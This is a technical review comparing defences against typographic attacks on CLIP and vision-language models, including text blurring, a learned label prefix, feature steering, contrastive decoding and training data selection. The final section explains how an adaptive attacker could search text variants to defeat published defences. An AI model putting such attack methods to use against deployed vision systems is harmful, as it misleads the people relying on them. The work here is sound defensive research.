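Detecting and blurring text in an image protects CLIP from printed words better than silencing heads does, and it barely reduces performance on clean images. The other alternatives' advantage over silencing heads is less clear. These comparisons all use fixed sets of attacks, so they don't show how well a defence would work against an attacker who keeps changing the text until the attack succeeds.

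### Blurring the text before classification

Hufe and colleagues tested blurring at a reviewer's request. The method leaves CLIP alone and changes the image:

1. A text detector called PaddleOCR finds the regions that contain text.
2. A strong Gaussian blur makes those regions unreadable.
3. CLIP classifies the altered image.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with printed text.

| Model | No defence | Text blurred | Heads silenced (Dyslexify) | Both |
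|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 80.8% | 78.6% | 80.5% |

Blurring beats silencing heads at every model size, by 1.7 to 10.8 percentage points. On ViT-G, blurring recovers 90% of the accuracy lost to the text, compared with 60% for silencing heads. On images without added text, blurring changes accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Doing both is no better than blurring alone, presumably because the blur leaves little text for the heads to pass on.

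Hufe and colleagues accept that blurring is a strong baseline, but they point out that its detector has to run on every image, while silencing heads adds no computation at run time. This is a fair objection, but they don't measure the extra computation, so we can't weigh it against the gain in accuracy. It would matter most on a device with little computing power. A search engine that stores a vector for each image would need to run the detector only once per image. They also argue that blurring doesn't explain why CLIP makes these errors. That matters to researchers, but it gives an operator no reason to choose silencing heads, the weaker defence.

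A better reason for caution is that all the added text in the test was in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial, which a text detector should find easily. Blurring might miss more handwritten text, but Hufe and colleagues report no blurring results on the photographs with handwritten notes, where Dyslexify also helps.

The strength of the blur probably matters too. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, restyling the words, which included blurring them, helped LVLMs much less than removing their meaning, so a blur that leaves a word legible may do little.

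Like silencing heads, blurring removes useful text. But the operator still has the original image and can use it when a question requires reading. The method also needs no access to the model's internals, so it could protect an LVLM available only as an online service. Hufe and colleagues tested it only on CLIP.

### Changing the labels instead of the image encoder

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed the text that CLIP compares with the image and left the image encoder unchanged. They inserted an invented word, the prefix, before each class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a DP dog". An image of a dog with a "mouse" tag may be close to "a photo of a mouse", but should be less close to "a photo of a DP mouse".

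The prefix is a single vector, which they learn from pairs of images with and without a misleading word. Training minimises

L = L₀ + 3L₁

where L₀ is the usual classification loss on the attacked image, using the labels with the prefix. It is small when CLIP gives the true object a high probability. L₁ measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's probabilities on the clean image (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). It discourages the prefix from altering what the class names mean.

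Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with two earlier defences on ViT-B/32. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output vectors. The other, PAINT, comes from the same work as the PAINT photographs. It fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images, then averages the new weights with the original ones. The table gives average accuracy on ten datasets, the same ten with printed text added, and three collections of real-world attacks.

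| Defence | Original images | With printed text | Real-world attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned transformation | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Fine-tuning worked better against printed text, which it had trained on, while the prefix worked better on the real-world collections and lost less accuracy on the original images. Without further training, the prefix also worked on RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP, where it raised a standard detection score by 16.0 points on attacked images from the COCO dataset.

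Hufe and colleagues trained a prefix for ViT-L and compared it with Dyslexify.

| Test set | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT photographs | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

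Neither Dyslexify nor Defense-Prefix is clearly better on this model. Dyslexify does better on two of the three attacked collections, RTA-100 and PAINT, but its lead on PAINT is only five photographs. Defense-Prefix does better on Disentangling, by 40 photographs out of 180. Defense-Prefix has the higher average accuracy across the three collections, at 72.3% against 69.3%. Dyslexify gets more of the 1,290 photographs right in total, 903 against 850, because RTA-100 is much larger than the other two collections.

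Results on clean images are also mixed. Defense-Prefix gained 1.9 points on ImageNet-100, probably because it was trained on images of the same classes, but lost 3.4 points on Aircraft.

Liu and colleagues compared these defences on all five sizes of CLIP in their label-free suppression paper. The next table gives average accuracy, with the Dyslexify figures taken from their own rerun.

| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
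|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The two small collections are again hard to interpret, because the defences don't seem to have been tested on the same photographs. The percentages for Defense-Prefix fit totals of 180 Disentangling and 103 PAINT photographs, while those for Liu and colleagues' own methods fit 160 and 110. RTA-100 and the edited images allow a safer comparison. On both, silencing the heads chosen by text attribution beat Defense-Prefix on every model, by 2.6 to 12.1 points, and the lead was generally larger on the three biggest models.

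Defense-Prefix seems to suit small models best. Its accuracy on the Disentangling photographs fell steadily as model size increased, from 84.4% on ViT-B/16 to 50.0% on ViT-bigG/14. Azuma and Matsui developed the method on a small model, so their training settings may not suit large ones, but Liu and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

#### Compute and memory

Dyslexify is faster to set up than Defense-Prefix on two of the three models that Hufe and colleagues timed. With the full ImageNet-100 training set and one H200 processor, Dyslexify took 1.1 hours on ViT-B and 6.7 hours on ViT-H, while Defense-Prefix took 4.1 and 11.0 hours. On ViT-L, both took about six and a half hours. Dyslexify's search and Defense-Prefix's training each need to run only once.

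Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Dyslexify ran on all five models on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, but Hufe and colleagues ran out of memory when they trained a prefix for models larger than ViT-L. This limit must depend on the card, because they also give a training time for the larger ViT-H on the H200.

Defense-Prefix may take less computation to train than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe it as computationally demanding because training passes gradients through the whole image encoder. That shouldn't be necessary under Azuma and Matsui's definition, because the prefix enters only the text encoder and the image encoder is frozen. An implementation could therefore compute each training image's vector once and reuse it.

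The choice may depend more on how the operator uses CLIP than on training time. Defense-Prefix doesn't change image vectors, so a company with millions of stored vectors can adopt it without reprocessing the images. Leaving out the prefix restores the original model, including its ability to read. But Defense-Prefix can't be used in a typical LVLM, which takes CLIP's image vectors without its text encoder and so has no label texts to add a prefix to.

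### Steering individual features

A head can carry several kinds of information, and silencing it removes them all. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to remove only the features that respond to text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of ViT-B/32. Like the sparse dictionaries that Liu and colleagues use to rank heads, a sparse autoencoder describes a vector x as a sum of features from a long list:

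x ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ nⱼ

where nⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is its activation and b is a constant vector. Steering feature k means replacing its activation with a chosen value s:

x′ = x + (s − fₖ) nₖ

Setting s to 0 suppresses the feature. If one feature represents lettering and another represents fur, suppressing the first could remove the lettering without affecting the fur, even if the same head supplied both.

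Joseph and colleagues also measured how precisely features control CLIP's output. They raised each feature to a very high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over about 5,000 words. A feature that spreads all the probability evenly over n words scores about 1/n. Of 12,000 features in layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. In a sample from that layer, steering features reached about 550 of the words, while steering single neurons reached about 50.

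These figures show that many features can control the output when pushed far beyond their normal range. A defence, however, works only if suppressing a few features stops a word from having an effect. This could be difficult if many features carry information about the word. In Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders, each patch token activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2, a language model.

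Joseph and colleagues report that steering features gives state-of-the-art protection against typographic attacks, and that it worked best in the middle layers on their tasks. But they made this claim before Hufe and colleagues published Dyslexify, which silences heads instead. Liu and colleagues later judged the reported performance of feature steering comparable to Defense-Prefix's. They left feature steering out of their own experiments because of limits on the available code, although Joseph and colleagues say they have released theirs. It is therefore unclear whether steering features works better than silencing heads.

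The result for the middle layers is another sign that Liu and colleagues may miss some text by searching only the last layers.

### When the misleading text is in the prompt

Blurring and Defense-Prefix can't correct a false claim in the prompt. The alternatives to silencing heads in the language model either change how the model selects words or train it to rely more on the image.

#### Contrastive decoding

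Contrastive decoding compares the model's normal prediction with one it makes when it can't see the image properly. If an answer stays likely without the image, it probably comes from the prompt or from habit. For each possible next word y, the method computes

score(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | image, prompt) − α log p(y | distorted image, prompt)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Take the question about the colour of the dog's collar when the picture shows only a cat, and treat each answer as a single word. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "there is no dog" 0.4. With a distorted image, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the model now rejects the premise.

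The weaker prediction can also come from masking the model's internal attention to the image, without changing the image itself. Unlike pruning, this method suppresses heads the model needs, then subtracts the poor prediction that results. Either version slows the model down because it needs two predictions for every word.

Contrastive decoding reduced premise-following less than MACI did, and it could also make typographic attacks worse. If a picture of a cat has the word "goose" on it, distorting the image hides the word as well as the cat. "Goose" then becomes less likely in the prediction from the distorted image, so the method may favour it as if the image supported it.

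#### Training on examples that need the image

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, tried to address the problem during training. Many training questions can be answered from common sense, so a model can learn to answer them without using the image. Lee and Hwang measure how much the image helps with each example:

VIG = log [PPL(answer | question) / PPL(answer | question, image)]

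VIG is visual information gain, and PPL is perplexity, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. A heavily blurred image stands in for a missing one. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", VIG was 0.92 with a matching photograph, 0.41 with a photograph of a cat that wasn't white, and −0.52 with a photograph of a dog.

They also calculate VIG for each token in the answer. VIG was high for words such as "black" and "standing" and close to zero for "a" and "of". They then keep the 70% of examples with the highest VIG and train only on answer tokens above the same threshold.

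Lee and Hwang tested the trained model on questions whose prompts included a false description of the image. It answered more of these correctly than the standard LLaVA-1.5 7B, though the two did about equally well without the false description. They report that the trained model resists such descriptions much better than contrastive decoding does.

Its advantage over inference-time methods is less consistent on general benchmarks. The next table compares it with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), with PAI, which increases attention to the image, and with VAR, which redistributes attention. The hallucination columns give the share of captions that mention an absent object and the share of answers on another benchmark, MMHal, that contain made-up content.

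| Method | Document questions | Object questions (F1) | Captions with absent objects | Made-up content in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaVA-1.5 7B | 22.3% | 85.9 | 52.9% | 71.3% |
| VCD | 23.0% | 86.5 | 49.8% | 76.0% |
| PAI | 22.0% | 86.0 | 35.5% | 72.3% |
| VAR | 23.1% | 86.1 | 50.1% | 62.9% |
| VIG training | 22.5% | 85.9 | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| VIG training with VAR | 23.2% | 87.0 | 45.0% | 58.9% |

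PAI prevented far more mentions of absent objects in captions, and VAR was slightly better on two measures and almost equal on a third. VIG training adds no computation when the model answers and combines well with the other methods, but it requires access to the training data and a new round of training.

Choosing good examples wasn't enough by itself. When Lee and Hwang selected the top 70% of examples but trained on every token in the answers, the score on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 65.5 to 57.6. Lee and Hwang write that this version outperformed the standard model on all four benchmarks, but in their table it does worse on two. Adding token selection raised the MMBench score to 66.3.

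VIG training probably won't protect a model against misleading words in the image, because these count as visual information too. The selection kept 98.4% of the examples from OCR-VQA, a dataset about reading text in images, but only 44.2% of those from GQA, whose questions depend less on the image. This should help the model keep its ability to read, but it might also teach it to trust printed words more.

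### Attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a security defence against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get round it. Hufe and colleagues write that such a test isn't feasible for Dyslexify because typographic attacks are not differentiable. Many attacks on image classifiers use gradients to find tiny pixel changes that increase the model's error. An attacker can't turn one word into another through such small changes, so there is no gradient to follow between words.

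But an attacker can search without a gradient. Someone who can submit images to the defended model can try different versions of the text, see which ones mislead it and continue from the more successful ones. This search adapts to the defence automatically because it keeps only what works against the defended model, so the attacker doesn't need to know which heads are silent. Hufe and colleagues have published their protected models, so anyone, including researchers who want to improve the defence, can run such tests on their own computer.

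Attacks planned without gradients already work well on undefended LVLMs, as the self-generated attacks in Lu and colleagues' tests showed.

Average accuracy on a fixed test set can hide this weakness. Let c(x, t) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly with text t added, and 0 otherwise. Most published figures estimate

average accuracy = mean over x and t of c(x, t)

An attacker who can try every text in some set cares about the worst result for each image:

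worst-case accuracy = mean over x of minₜ c(x, t)

Suppose there are ten possible texts, and on every image the model resists nine of them. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because one text still works on each image. Real attackers can try only a limited number of texts, so the model's accuracy against them would fall between these two figures.

Liu and colleagues describe their method as a static defence against a fixed family of attacks. Because their scores respond to the form of writing and not its meaning, they expect their choice of heads to still work if an attacker changes the wording or font. They concede that they didn't test unusual lettering or attacks on heads that the scores didn't select. They also list handwriting as untested, but three of their test collections include handwritten notes, so the gap in testing may be smaller than they suggest.

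An adaptive attacker could also exploit any information about words that still reaches the class token without passing through the silenced heads. Hufe and colleagues warn that attackers could use knowledge of the text-reading heads to make those heads attend more to the image. This mainly threatens unprotected models, because a silenced head passes nothing to the class token wherever it attends.

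The other defences also have weaknesses. Blurring fails when CLIP can read text that the detector misses. Defense-Prefix leaves the word in the image vector and relies on one learned vector to counter it. Unlike constant suppression, gating lets an attacker evade the defence with a word that misleads the model without making the selected heads unusually active.

A fair comparison would give the attacker the same number of attempts against each defence and against a model with randomly chosen heads silenced. It would count an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly on every attempt. The advantage of silencing the selected heads over random ones could change considerably in such a test, because the attacker would search for words that influence the model through other heads.
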